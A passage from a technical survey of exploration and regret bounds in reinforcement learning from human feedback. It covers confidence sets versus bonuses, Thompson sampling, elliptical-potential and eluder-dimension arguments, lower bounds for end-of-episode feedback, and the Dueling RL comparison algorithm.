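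The two approaches agree on any policy that always produces the same trajectory, but they can differ on other policies. Suppose two reward functions remain in the confidence set. One gives trajectory A a reward of 1 and trajectory B a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. A policy that produces A and B equally often is worth one half under both functions, so joint maximisation gives it a value of one half. Trajectory bonuses raise A and B separately to their highest plausible reward, which is 1 in each case, so they give the policy a value of 1 and encourage the learner to explore it even though its value is already certain.

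Joint maximisation has a simple formula when the reward is a sum over steps. Let d_π be the vector of how often policy π visits each pair of state and action on average, and let Λ_t be the design matrix built from past visit counts. If the confidence set contains every r within distance c of the estimate r̂, measured in Λ_t, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

max over r of d_π · r = d_π · r̂ + c · ‖d_π‖_{Λ_t⁻¹}.

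Efroni and colleagues analyse an algorithm that maximises this expression over policies, for an environment whose probabilities the learner knows. The last term makes the maximisation difficult. It is a convex function of d_π, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible visit vectors. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state and step. With ten states, four actions and 50 steps, there are about 10^301 such policies. Maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known that works on every instance. Efroni and colleagues do not show that maximising over visit vectors is one of the hard cases, but they have no efficient algorithm for it either.

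The norm also rules out dynamic programming, the usual method for finding the best policy. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the episode, finding the best last action in each state, then the best action before it, and so on. This requires the total to be a sum of separate contributions from each step, but the norm of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the norms of its terms.

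*A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) shows that joint maximisation and dynamic programming can be compatible. The learner in this setting knows the reward of every step and is uncertain only about the transition probabilities, which have a separate confidence set for each state-action pair. The joint problem multiplies two unknowns, the visit frequencies and the transition probabilities. Treating each product as a single unknown makes the problem convex and therefore tractable, and its dual is an ordinary dynamic programme with a bonus at each step. The bonus for an action is the largest amount by which any plausible set of next-state probabilities could raise the expected future value. Every algorithm that searches over plausible environments in this way is therefore equivalent to one that adds bonuses.

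The argument works only if the uncertainty separates into independent pieces. Uncertainty about rewards doesn't, because the feedback is on whole trajectories. If the robot learns only the combined reward of a fold and a smoothing movement, a higher reward for one implies a lower reward for the other. Treating the two rewards as independent would let both be high at once, as in the example with A and B.

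Random draws avoid the search over reward functions. Efroni and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the estimate, with covariance v²Λ_t⁻¹ and v² equal to 9|S||A|H times a logarithm. The noise is large in directions where the data provide little information. It is also correlated across rewards, so when only the sum of two rewards is well determined, the noise in one largely cancels the noise in the other. The noisy reward is one number per state and action, so dynamic programming can find its best policy. In the opening example, one could draw A's score from a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.22, and B's from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. B would score higher about 28% of the time, whereas the bonus always selects B.

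The regret bound is worse because the draw is optimistic only some of the time. With known transition probabilities, the bound rises from order |S||A|H√T to (|S||A|)^(3/2)·H√T, a factor of 6.3 for 40 state-action pairs. These are upper bounds, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference. When the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, Efroni and colleagues keep a count-based bonus of about H/√N(s, a) for those estimates and randomise only the reward.

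Generating the noise is the slowest part of this algorithm, and the time it takes grows as the cube of |S||A|. Efroni and colleagues therefore refresh the estimate and its matrix only when the matrix's determinant has grown by a set factor. With a factor of two, the 40-pair problem needs at most 544 refreshes in 10,000 episodes by their bound, and the effect on regret is minor.

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) applies the same idea to comparisons. Thompson sampling starts from a prior distribution over possible answers and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each round, the paper's algorithm draws one value function from the updated distribution, runs the policy that is best for it, and has a person compare the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. Given the data so far, the drawn function and the true one have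 the same distribution, so the best value under the drawn function equals, on average, the true best value. This equality replaces the upper bound used in the other methods.

Feng and Fu prove regret of order √T, but the result mostly concerns how many labels are needed. They average over environments drawn from a known prior and assume that a planner can find the best policy for any drawn function. Drawing from the updated distribution is the computational bottleneck, and they note that the approximations used in practice lack guarantees. Their bound also depends on the size of an enlarged function class. They acknowledge that for a finite set of candidate functions this can make the bound grow in proportion to T, which guarantees nothing.

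### When the best action depends on the past

Good-or-bad labels also make planning harder because the better action can depend on the score so far, even when the state of the clothes is the same. Suppose the robot has one action left. A safe move leaves its total score unchanged, while a risky move raises or lowers it by 3 with equal chance. If the score so far is −4, the safe move gives a 1.8% chance of a good label and the risky move 13.5%. If the score so far is +4, the safe move gives 98.2% and the risky move 86.5%. The better action changes because the logistic function curves upwards below zero and downwards above it.

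To allow for this in full generality, a planner needs an entry for every possible history. With ten states, four actions and 50 steps, there are about 10^80 complete histories.

Chatterji and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm that can be computed, under two extra assumptions. One is that the features are additive, so that φ(τ) is a sum of contributions φ_h(s_h, a_h) from each step. The history then matters only through running totals. The reward bonus is still the norm of a sum, so the algorithm replaces it with the sum of the norms:

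√κ · γ_t · (‖φ_1(s_1, a_1)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹} + … + ‖φ_H(s_H, a_H)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}).

By the triangle inequality, the new bonus is never smaller than the original, so the reward remains optimistic. But the new bonus may be much larger and stay that way, because it depends on the separate effects of actions, and the data cannot distinguish the effects of two actions that always occur together.

The other assumption, explorability, excludes such cases. It requires that features from different steps be orthogonal and that, for every direction in feature space, some policy reach an average of at least ω > 0 in that direction. The algorithm relies on this assumption to build a set of exploratory policies before the main loop, without human labels. It repeatedly finds the direction that its data cover least and trains a policy with a standard method, using progress in that direction as a temporary reward, until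 every direction has enough coverage. In episode t of the main loop, the robot follows a randomly chosen exploratory policy with probability 1/t^(1/3).

Explorability is a restrictive condition. It fails when features are built mechanically, with one for every combination of step, state and action. Every trajectory contains exactly one action at step 1 and one at step 2, so the difference between those two counts is zero under every policy. Exploration therefore cannot make progress in that direction of feature space, and someone has to supply more compact features.

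With both assumptions, dynamic programming works again. The planner keeps three running totals (the score, the reward bonus and the environment bonus), rounds each to a grid, and computes the best action for every combination of state and rounded totals. For a policy within ε of the best, the grid needs about 12H²ζ/ε intervals, where ζ bounds the size of the totals. The running time is polynomial but impractical. Even with ζ = 1, H = 50 and ε = 0.1, there are 300,000 intervals for each total and 2.7 × 10^16 combinations for each state and step. The planner does not need to track the environment bonus, which is added at the end, but the other two totals still give 90 billion combinations.

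With these changes, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Part of the increase comes from the exploratory episodes, which number about 1.5·T^(2/3) by round T. The looser bonus adds regret of the same order, because it can exceed the original bonus by a factor that grows as T^(1/6), and √T · T^(1/6) = T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, reaching an average shortfall of 1% takes 10,000 episodes at the √T rate and a million at the T^(2/3) rate. Planning only to within ε adds at most εT to the regret, so choosing ε = 1/T^(1/3) preserves the T^(2/3) rate.

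### Policy gradients with exploration

Large problems need a method that does not tabulate states. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in small steps in the direction that raises the average reward. The simplest, REINFORCE, samples trajectories and makes every action in a trajectory more likely in proportion to that trajectory's reward. It needs only one reward per trajectory, so it suits feedback on whole trajectories.

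Chatterji and colleagues use REINFORCE in their only experiment. An agent on a 10 × 15 grid has 30 steps to reach a goal, and an attempt is labelled good if the agent spends the last three steps on or next to the goal. Over 40 runs, the agent learned to do this from labels alone. The experiment used no bonus, reward model or human judges, so it does not test their algorithm. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of samples REINFORCE needs can grow exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. They conjecture that adding an exploration bonus would fix this.

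Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, prove a result of this kind for a related method. Their episodes end with a fixed probability at each step, and L denotes the average length. The algorithm works in phases. In each phase it

1. pools the states and actions that all its earlier policies have visited;
2. collects comparisons between trajectories that start from this pool and follow earlier policies, and trajectories from a fixed baseline policy;
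3. fits an additive reward to all the comparisons of that phase;
4. adds a bonus of L to every pair of state and action that the pool covers poorly, and nothing to the others;
5. improves the policy over many gradient steps, always starting from the pool.

Poorly covered actions earn a fixed bonus, and other actions earn none. The bonus equals the highest total reward an average-length episode could earn, so reaching a poorly covered action is worth at least as much as anything the learner can already do. Starting from the pool matters because a gradient method learns only about situations it encounters. If an earlier policy got halfway to a distant goal, later training can start from there.

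At each gradient step, the algorithm uses the natural policy gradient, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value and then rescales the probabilities. The final policy's shortfall is the sum of several errors that shrink at different rates. The error from the reward estimate contains √κ and falls only as the inverse fourth root of the number of comparisons per phase, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Another error, from the limits of linear features, vanishes only if the environment has a suitable structure.

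Du and colleagues use their analysis to explain why RLHF needs little human feedback compared with simulated experience. The reward estimate stays fixed for the M gradient steps of each phase, so comparisons make up roughly 1/M of the data. They tested the algorithm on an environment with 22 states and two chains of five levels, which they call locks. Wrong actions lead to dead ends with a reward of 0.02 per level, while the reward is 0.3 at the end of one chain and 1 at the end of the other. An agent acting at random would reach the best ending about once in 3,800 attempts even if no episode stopped early. Over 50 runs, the algorithm performed about as well as an earlier method that has access to the true rewards.

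The share of human data is small partly because it is measured against a large number of simulated trajectories. The experiment used 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons, or 75,000 in total, for a problem with 22 states. The same 75,000 comparisons are 1% of the 7.7 million simulated trajectories at M = 50 and 0.25% of the 30 million at M = 200. The benchmark method also explores, so the test does not show how much the bonus contributed.

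### When the policy step is only approximate

Developers of language models use policy gradients too, but they cannot check how close the result is to the best policy for the given reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can be very far from the best policy even when the reward model is accurate. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The speed of training depends on a different quantity, the reward variance, defined as the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy tends to produce.

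If that variance is low, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, whether one measures progress by the reward model or by the true reward. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the likely ones, so training a policy on it can be arbitrarily slow. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, they also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains the policy quickly, because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others.

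In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter open language model, against several reward models. A strong existing reward model stood in for the true reward. One of the models tested was a copy of it with the gaps between scores compressed, which kept the ranking perfect but gave it a variance of only 0.11. The five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs. Training on the compressed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on the true reward itself.

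After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations are based on only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to demonstrate this difference. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because policies trained on inaccurate models stop improving sooner and may get worse. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

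The result matters for optimism because a bonus is largest on responses that the current policy seldom writes, and those contribute little to the reward variance. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, writes one of them once in a million times, and receives a bonus that makes the rare response's reward 1 higher than the other's. The exact maximiser switches to the rare response, almost completely even with a KL penalty of β = 0.02, but the reward variance under the current policy is only about one in a million. Without the penalty, the ordinary gradient of expected reward with respect to the rare response's log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is that response's probability. With a step size of 1, raising p to one half takes about a million steps. The natural policy gradient divides by p(1 − p), so each step adds 1 to the log-odds and 14 steps are enough.

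Both figures assume exact gradients. In practice a trainer estimates them from samples, which will hardly ever include the rare response. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a pool of everything that earlier policies visited, though the pool still lacks anything those policies never reached. Razin and colleagues note that the natural gradient is also infeasible for large language models, because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For Pythia-2.8B that matrix would have about 8 × 10^18 entries.

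The allowance of εT for approximate planning does not help here, because in the two-response example the trained policy falls short of the best optimistic value by almost 1 in every round, and the allowance therefore grows in proportion to T. Each new batch of responses resembles the last, so nobody judges the rare response and its bonus does not shrink.

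## Why the total regret stays small

An optimistic learner sometimes picks a bad trajectory only because few people have judged it. A regret bound limits the total reward lost to such picks. The choice between trajectories A and B from the previous section illustrates all three steps of the proof.

### The proof for two trajectories

Let p_A and p_B be the true chances that a person calls A and B good. A trajectory's total is the average of its labels so far plus 1/√n, where n is the number of those labels. In each round the learner picks the trajectory with the higher total. Each trajectory has one label before round 1, so n is never zero. Assume that B is the better trajectory and that the confidence bounds hold, so each average is always within 1/√n of the true chance.

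1. The highest total is at least p_B. B's average is at most 1/√n_B below p_B, so adding the bonus brings it up to p_B or higher. The learner picks the highest total, so the total of whatever it picks is at least p_B too.
2. The regret of a round is at most twice the bonus of the trajectory picked. Picking B costs nothing, and picking A costs p_B − p_A. By step 1, p_B is at most A's total, which is A's average plus 1/√n_A. A's average is in turn at most p_A + 1/√n_A. The cost is therefore at most 2/√n_A.
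3. The bonuses add up slowly. Every pick of A adds a label, so the bonuses for successive picks are 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. The first N of these sum to less than 2√N, the area under the curve 1/√x from 0 to N. With N_A picks of A and N_B picks of B, the regret is at most 4√N_A + 4√N_B. Since N_A + N_B = T, this is largest when both equal T/2, which gives 4√(2T).

A pick can add a lot of regret only if the trajectory's bonus is large, and every such pick makes that bonus smaller. The total regret is at most about 566 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.057 per round, and at most 5,657 over a million rounds, or 0.006 per round.

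The bound covers every possible pair of chances, and most pairs are easier than the worst case. If A's chance is 60% and B's is 80%, each wrong pick adds 0.2 to the regret, so under step 2 the learner can pick A only while 2/√n_A is at least 0.2. It can therefore make at most 100 wrong picks, and its total regret never exceeds 20, however long it continues.

The bonus must be wider than 1/√n to justify the assumption about the confidence bounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n labels misses the true chance by more than c/√n with probability at most 2·exp(−2c²), which is 27% at c = 1. Setting c = 2.6 is enough for all the bounds to hold throughout 10,000 rounds with 95% probability, and it raises the regret bound to about 1,475. For a million rounds, c = 3.0 is enough and the bound is about 17,000, or 0.017 a round. Because c grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the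 number of rounds, it hardly affects how fast the regret bound grows.

A policy can produce many different trajectories, but only the one it does produce in a round gets a label. By the same argument, the round's regret is at most twice the average bonus over the trajectories the policy might produce. The difference between this average and the bonus of the trajectory produced has mean zero, so the differences largely cancel over many rounds. Chatterji and colleagues bound the sum of these differences by 4√(T log(6 log T/δ)), which is also of order √T.

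### Linear rewards and the elliptical potential

Counting labels separately for each trajectory does not work for the clothes-folding robot. With about 10^80 possible histories, it will hardly ever see the same trajectory twice, and the bonuses would never shrink. Linear rewards avoid this, because the bonus depends only on features, which different trajectories share. It is a multiple of the design-matrix term

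x_t = ‖φ(τ_t)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.

The elliptical-potential bound limits the sum of the squares of x_t over all rounds. For feature vectors of length at most 1 and a design matrix that starts from λI with λ ≥ 1,

x_1² + … + x_T² ≤ 2d · log(1 + T/(λd)).

The proof tracks how the determinant of the design matrix grows. Adding the trajectory τ_t multiplies the determinant by 1 + x_t², so its logarithm rises by log(1 + x_t²), which is at least x_t²/2 because x_t is at most 1. The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues whose sum is at most λd + T, and a product with a fixed sum is largest when all its factors are equal. The logarithm therefore rises by at most d · log(1 + T/(λd)) in total, and doubling this gives the bound on the sum of the x_t².

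The name comes from the ellipsoid formed by the plausible weight vectors. For a fixed confidence radius, its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. Each trajectory in a poorly covered direction noticeably shrinks the ellipsoid, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

Regret involves the sum of the x_t themselves. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(T · Σx_t²), so it is at most of order √(dT), up to a logarithmic factor.

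In a small example, trajectory A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). After 100 labels each for A and B, with λ = 1, the design matrix is 101 times the identity. C then has x = 1/√101, about 0.1, the same as A and B, even though C has no labels. With two features and 10,000 rounds, the x_t add up to at most 584, however many trajectories the learner can choose from.

The bound is weaker when there are more features. With one feature for every combination of step, state and action, the robot has 2,000 features, and the same sum over 10,000 rounds can reach about 8,500. That is only slightly below 10,000, the most the sum could be when each x_t is at most 1. Over a million rounds the limit is about 158,000, or 0.16 a round.

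### The eluder dimension

A general class of reward functions has no design matrix, so the proof instead adds up the gaps between the surviving candidates' rewards. Their sum is small if the learner can encounter only a limited number of inputs whose rewards it can't predict from earlier ones. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures that number.

A new trajectory is ε-independent of a list of trajectories if two candidate functions nearly agree on the list (the squares of their differences sum to at most ε²) but differ by more than ε on the new trajectory. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is ε′-independent of its predecessors, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

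For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is about d. If two candidate reward models agree exactly on trajectories whose feature vectors span all d dimensions, they agree on every trajectory, so no later trajectory can be a surprise. Allowing small disagreements adds a logarithmic factor.

A combination lock is the opposite case. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) uses one with H dials and |A| positions on each. Suppose the reward is 1 for the secret code and 0 for every other code. A wrong guess then rules out only the code that was tried. With four dials of ten digits, there are 10,000 codes, and the eluder dimension is at least 9,998.

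When labels arrive only at the end of the episode, the reward part of the regret bound of Kausik and colleagues is of order

√(d_E · d_C · T),

up to logarithms. Here d_E is the eluder dimension and d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate to within 1/T. The factor d_C comes from the margin of the confidence set, and d_E from the number of surprises. For linear rewards both are about d, which gives d√T.

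### The theorem of Chatterji and colleagues

The robot also has to learn how its actions change the clothes, so its regret bound has a part for the reward and a part for the environment. Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their first algorithm over T episodes is at most of order

[√(κd) · (d³ + B^(3/2)) + H√((H + |S|)|S||A|) + H²] · √T + (H + |S|) · H|S||A|,

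up to logarithmic factors. Regret here means lost probability of a good label.

| Part of the bound | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| √κ | the flattest part of the logistic curve, which widens the error bound |
| √d | the elliptical-potential bound |
| d³ + B^(3/2) | the confidence radius γ_T |
| √(\|S\|\|A\|) | the sum of 1/√N(s, a) over all pairs of state and action |
| √(H + \|S\|) | the factor ℓ in the environment bonus, which has to cover every history and every possible function of the next state |
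| H, in front of the square root | the size of the optimistic total, which includes the environment bonuses and can reach nearly 2H |
| H² | chance differences between the trajectory a policy produced and its average |
| (H + \|S\|) · H\|S\|\|A\| | early visits, while the environment bonus is still at its cap of 2 |

One step of the proof appears to be slightly wrong because it assumes that the visit counts N(s, a) add up to T, whereas T episodes contain T(H − 1) state transitions. Correcting this multiplies the term H√((H + |S|)|S||A|) by about √H, or about 7 for a 50-step episode, but doesn't change the √T rate.

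Even without that correction, the environment terms are far from the best possible. Chatterji and colleagues compare their bound with √(H|S||A|T), the optimal order when every step has its own visible reward. For ten states, four actions and 50 steps, the optimal order gives about 45√T, while their two environment terms come to roughly 4,900√T. They attribute the extra factors to rewards that depend on the whole history and arrive only once per episode.

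The reward term is even looser. With ten features, B = 1 and δ = 5%, its explicit version stays above T, the largest possible regret, for about the first 2 × 10^21 episodes.

### What any optimistic algorithm has to establish

Kausik and colleagues separate the part of the proof that is the same for every such algorithm from the part that depends on the problem. They call a pair of an environment P and a reward function f a model, and V(P, f, π) is the value of policy π under that model. In round t, a generic algorithm finds a policy π_t and a plausible model (P_t, f_t) by joint maximisation. Three conditions are enough for a regret bound:

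- With high probability, the confidence set contains the true model (P⋆, f⋆) in every round.
- For any choice of one plausible model per round, replacing its environment with the true one changes the values of the policies played by at most C_P in total.
- In the true environment, replacing the plausible rewards with the true reward changes those values by at most C_F in total.

The regret is then at most of order C_P + C_F. The proof takes only a few lines. Because the true model is in the set, the optimistic value V(P_t, f_t, π_t) is at least the best policy's true value, so the round's regret is at most

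[V(P_t, f_t, π_t) − V(P⋆, f_t, π_t)] + [V(P⋆, f_t, π_t) − V(P⋆, f⋆, π_t)].

Over all rounds, the first bracket sums to at most C_P and the second to at most C_F. In the example with A and B, the environment is fully known, so C_P is zero, and C_F is 4√(2T).

Almost all of the proof consists of showing that the conditions hold for a particular class of models, using tools such as the elliptical potential and the eluder dimension. The last two conditions concern only the policies that the algorithm plays. The confidence set may stay large for trajectories that those policies never produce, provided that even the most favourable plausible reward doesn't make those trajectories worth trying. Regret can therefore be low even when the reward model is badly wrong about many of the trajectories it could score.

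Kausik and colleagues prove a similar theorem for algorithms that add bonuses. Their theorem requires a bonus that exceeds the estimation error for all policies at once, instead of a confidence set. One cannot check policies one by one, because the number of policies that use the history is of order |A|^((|S||A|)^H), which is 2^64 with two states, two actions and three steps. Their reward bonus avoids this problem because it is the largest gap between two surviving reward functions on each trajectory, averaged over the policy's trajectories, so the same calculation covers every policy.

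Kausik and colleagues developed the framework for people whose reactions change while they read or watch, for example from amused to frustrated, and who may give labels at several points in an episode. In the setting of Chatterji and colleagues, with linear features and one label at the end, the bound of Kausik and colleagues is of order (|S|√(H|A|) + d)√T, which reduces the dependence on the number of features from d^3.5 to d. The formula omits the slope of the feedback curve, which their assumptions keep away from zero. The slope must still matter, because they measure regret in reward, and the exponential lower bound for good-or-bad labels applies to regret measured that way.

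Because regret is measured against the best history-dependent policy, the agent may also need to use the history to keep its regret small. In one of the paper's examples, each next state is one of two with equal chance. A trajectory is good only if the agent takes one action until a particular state appears and the other action from then on. An agent that remembers whether the state has appeared succeeds every time. An agent that looks only at the current state and step succeeds in at most three episodes out of four, so its regret is at least T/4 however much it explores.

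### Why √T is the limit

No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because some differences are too small to detect in the time available. Suppose one trajectory has a 50.5% chance of a good label and the other 49.5%, and the learner knows both figures but not which belongs to which. Every label is then equally informative, whichever trajectory it comes from. Even with 10,000 labels, the best possible guess is wrong about 16% of the time, and in earlier rounds it is wrong more often. Each wrong pick adds 0.01 to the regret, so the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 16.

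With a million rounds and a gap of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the chance of a wrong guess at the end is the same, and the expected regret is at least about 160. A hundred times as many rounds multiplies both this lower limit and the upper limit of 4√(2T) by ten, so the two limits grow at the same rate, although they are far apart. With a KL penalty, regret can grow only logarithmically, as a later section explains.

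The upper and lower bounds agree much more closely in textbook reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues analyses an optimistic algorithm called UCB-VI, whose regret is of order √(|S||A|H³T) plus a term that does not grow with T. This regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors once T exceeds about |S|³|A|H³, which is 500 million episodes for ten states, four actions and 50 steps.

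The match depends on the UCB-VI bonus, which is more careful than the one Chatterji and colleagues use for the environment. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value, not to its full range. The H variances in an episode sum to at most H² on average, even though each could be as large as H². This is because surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, and they add up to the difference between the total reward and its expected value, which is at most H. Bounding each variance separately would give a total of H³, so the regret bound is smaller by a factor of √H.

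### When feedback comes only at the end

The lock shows how much a learner can lose when it gets no feedback during the episode. If each dial clicks at the right digit, opening a four-digit lock takes at most 40 tries, ten for each dial. If the only signal is whether the lock opens, it takes about 5,000 tries on average. Kausik and colleagues study a version with unreliable signals and prove that with feedback only at the end of the episode, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(|A|^H · T).

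Describing the lock with additive features reduces the number of features but makes the curvature constant κ enormous, so the difficulty remains. One feature for each position of each dial makes 40 features. A logistic score can then imitate the lock by giving the right code +5 and a code with one wrong digit −5. A code with four wrong digits scores −35, so κ is at least e^35, or about 10^15.

A large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard. For the lock with clicks, the eluder dimension of the last dial's reward is still exponential in H, because that dial clicks only if all the earlier digits are right. Kausik and colleagues therefore define a dimension that counts surprises at one dial only after the learner has nearly settled the earlier ones. For this lock, this new dimension equals the number of positions on a dial, which is ten, and an existing optimistic algorithm then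 has a polynomial regret bound.

The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially even when each episode has only two steps. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a class of two-step problems in which the learner knows the environment completely and the reward at each step is a function of a weighted sum of d features. With a label for every step, the learner can find an ε-optimal policy in about d²/ε² episodes. With only the total reward for each episode, any algorithm that comes within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least three quarters needs a number of episodes exponential in d.

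Their proof shows that learning from totals is as hard as a known problem in which the reward is flat almost everywhere. A small example shows how this can happen. At step 1 the learner picks a direction a, a vector of length 1 with d coordinates, and at step 2 it has nothing left to decide. Let x = w · a, where w is an unknown vector of length 1. The rewards are

step 1: (1 + x)/4 + max(0, x − ½)/2,
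step 2: (1 − x)/4.

With a label for each step, the learner can find w from the second reward, which is linear in a, by trying d different directions. The total, however, is ½ + max(0, x − ½)/2, which is exactly ½ unless x exceeds ½, so nearly all labels look the same and can't guide the search. The best direction has a total of 0.75. About 6% of directions have a total above ½ when d = 10, but only about one in 20 million do when d = 100.

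In the problems of Chen, Jia and colleagues, the reward at each step belongs to a simple class, but the total reward over a trajectory does not. The bound √(d_E · d_C · T) applies to these totals, so their eluder dimension must be exponential in d. The results for linear rewards do not have this problem because a sum of linear functions is linear.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that totals are nearly as good as labels for every step when a problem has low coverability. The coverability C is the smallest number for which some fixed distribution gives every state-action pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it. With finitely many states and actions, C is at most |S||A|, because the uniform distribution achieves this bound. Their algorithm needs about C·d·H³/ε² episodes when d parameters describe the candidate functions. This is only about H times as many as a comparable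 algorithm needs with a label for every step. They assume that the candidates include the true functions and that one step of dynamic programming stays within a known class. Low coverability rules out the example with directions, since no distribution can give a substantial probability to each of exponentially many directions.

That algorithm chooses the reward function and the value function together, favouring a pair that fits the data well and predicts a high value. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that fitting the reward first, and then being optimistic only about the values computed from it, can fail completely. The learner may keep returning to a region where new labels never correct the fitted reward, however many episodes it runs. The greedy learner that never retried trajectory B had the same problem. The bonus therefore has to cover uncertainty about both the reward and the environment.

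Part of the extra data needed to learn from totals is needed even without exploration. Ren and Xie (2026) study a learner that has a fixed set of labelled trajectories and cannot collect more in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* When the goal is the sum of the step rewards, they find that labelling only the total increases the number of trajectories needed by one factor of H. About H⁴/ε² trajectories are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, even with two actions and a deterministic environment.

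A learner can need far more trajectories when an episode succeeds only if every step does, as when the robot must fold every shirt correctly. Ren and Xie prove that the number can be of order 2^H, even if the data cover each individual step well. A policy that gets each step right half the time tries each right action often, but it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about once in 10^15 attempts.

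## Learning from comparisons between two trajectories

Most of the regret bounds so far assume that people label one trajectory at a time. With comparisons, the learner runs two policies in each round, and a person says only which of the two trajectories is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, the chance that τ_1 wins is σ(w⋆ · x), where

x = φ(τ_1) − φ(τ_2).

The comparison model is the good-or-bad model with the difference between two trajectories' features in place of one trajectory's features, so we can fit it and build the design matrix in the same way. But the labels only give information about features in which the two trajectories differ. If both piles have the same number of folded shirts, comparing them doesn't show how much a folded shirt is worth.

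Regret changes as well, because both trajectories come from policies that the learner chose to run. It becomes the average shortfall of the two:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [V(π⋆) − (V(π_t¹) + V(π_t²))/2].

Kausik and colleagues favour this measure for deployed systems because users who see two options should be satisfied with both. Running the best policy against itself adds no regret, but if that policy always folds the same way, the feature difference is zero and both labels are equally likely, so the learner learns nothing from the comparison. The learner therefore needs two policies that differ but are both close enough to optimal to keep regret low.

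### Dueling RL

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, handle the conflict by running only policies that could still be the best. Suppose first that the learner knows the environment's probabilities and can therefore compute φ(π), the average features of any policy π. Each round then has four steps:

1. Fit the weights w_t to all past comparisons by regularised maximum likelihood, and move them to the nearest permitted weights if they are too long.
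2. Keep π as a candidate if no other policy is clearly better, meaning that for every policy π′, (φ(π) − φ(π′)) · w_t + γ_t‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹} ≥ 0.
3. Among all pairs of candidates, choose the pair with the largest ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.
4. Run both policies, collect the label, and add the pair's feature difference to the design matrix Σ_t.

Suppose three policies have estimated scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the uncertainty about each difference is 0.3. The learner discards the third policy because it trails the best by 0.8, which is more than the uncertainty. It keeps the other two and compares them with each other. Step 3 chooses among the remaining policies by how much information a comparison could provide, not by their estimated scores.

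The regret proof needs one new idea, which is to bound how far π_t¹ falls short of the best policy π⋆ by the uncertainty of the pair the learner runs. While the confidence bounds hold, π⋆ is always a candidate. Since π_t¹ is a candidate too, its estimated score is at most γ_t‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π_t¹)‖ below that of π⋆. The estimated difference can be wrong by at most the same amount, so the true shortfall is at most twice this. Because the learner runs the most uncertain pair of candidates, the shortfall is at most 2γ_t‖φ(π_t¹) − φ(π_t²)‖, and the elliptical-potential bound limits the sum of these terms.

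When the environment is known, the regret is of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states and actions. This dependence on d and T is the best possible for linear rewards. However, the explicit constants are so large that with ten features, single scores between −1 and 1, and δ = 5%, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 170 million rounds.

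Pacchiano and colleagues compute κ over the range of a single trajectory's score. They should use the range of the difference between two trajectories' scores, which makes κ much larger.

When the environment is unknown, the learner estimates its probabilities from visit counts and computes average features under the estimate. It adds a bonus of the kind Chatterji and colleagues use to the test in step 2, so that errors in the estimated probabilities do not exclude the best policy. It adds the bonus again in step 3, which favours pairs that visit rarely tried actions. The regret is then of order

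κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^(3/2)·|S|√(|A|dT).

For ten states, four actions, 50 steps and ten features, the two environment terms come to about 72,000√T and the comparison term to 10κ√T. Learning the environment is the larger cost until κ exceeds about 7,200. (The abstract of the paper gives different formulas for both cases and leaves out κ, although both theorems contain it.)

### A version that a computer can run

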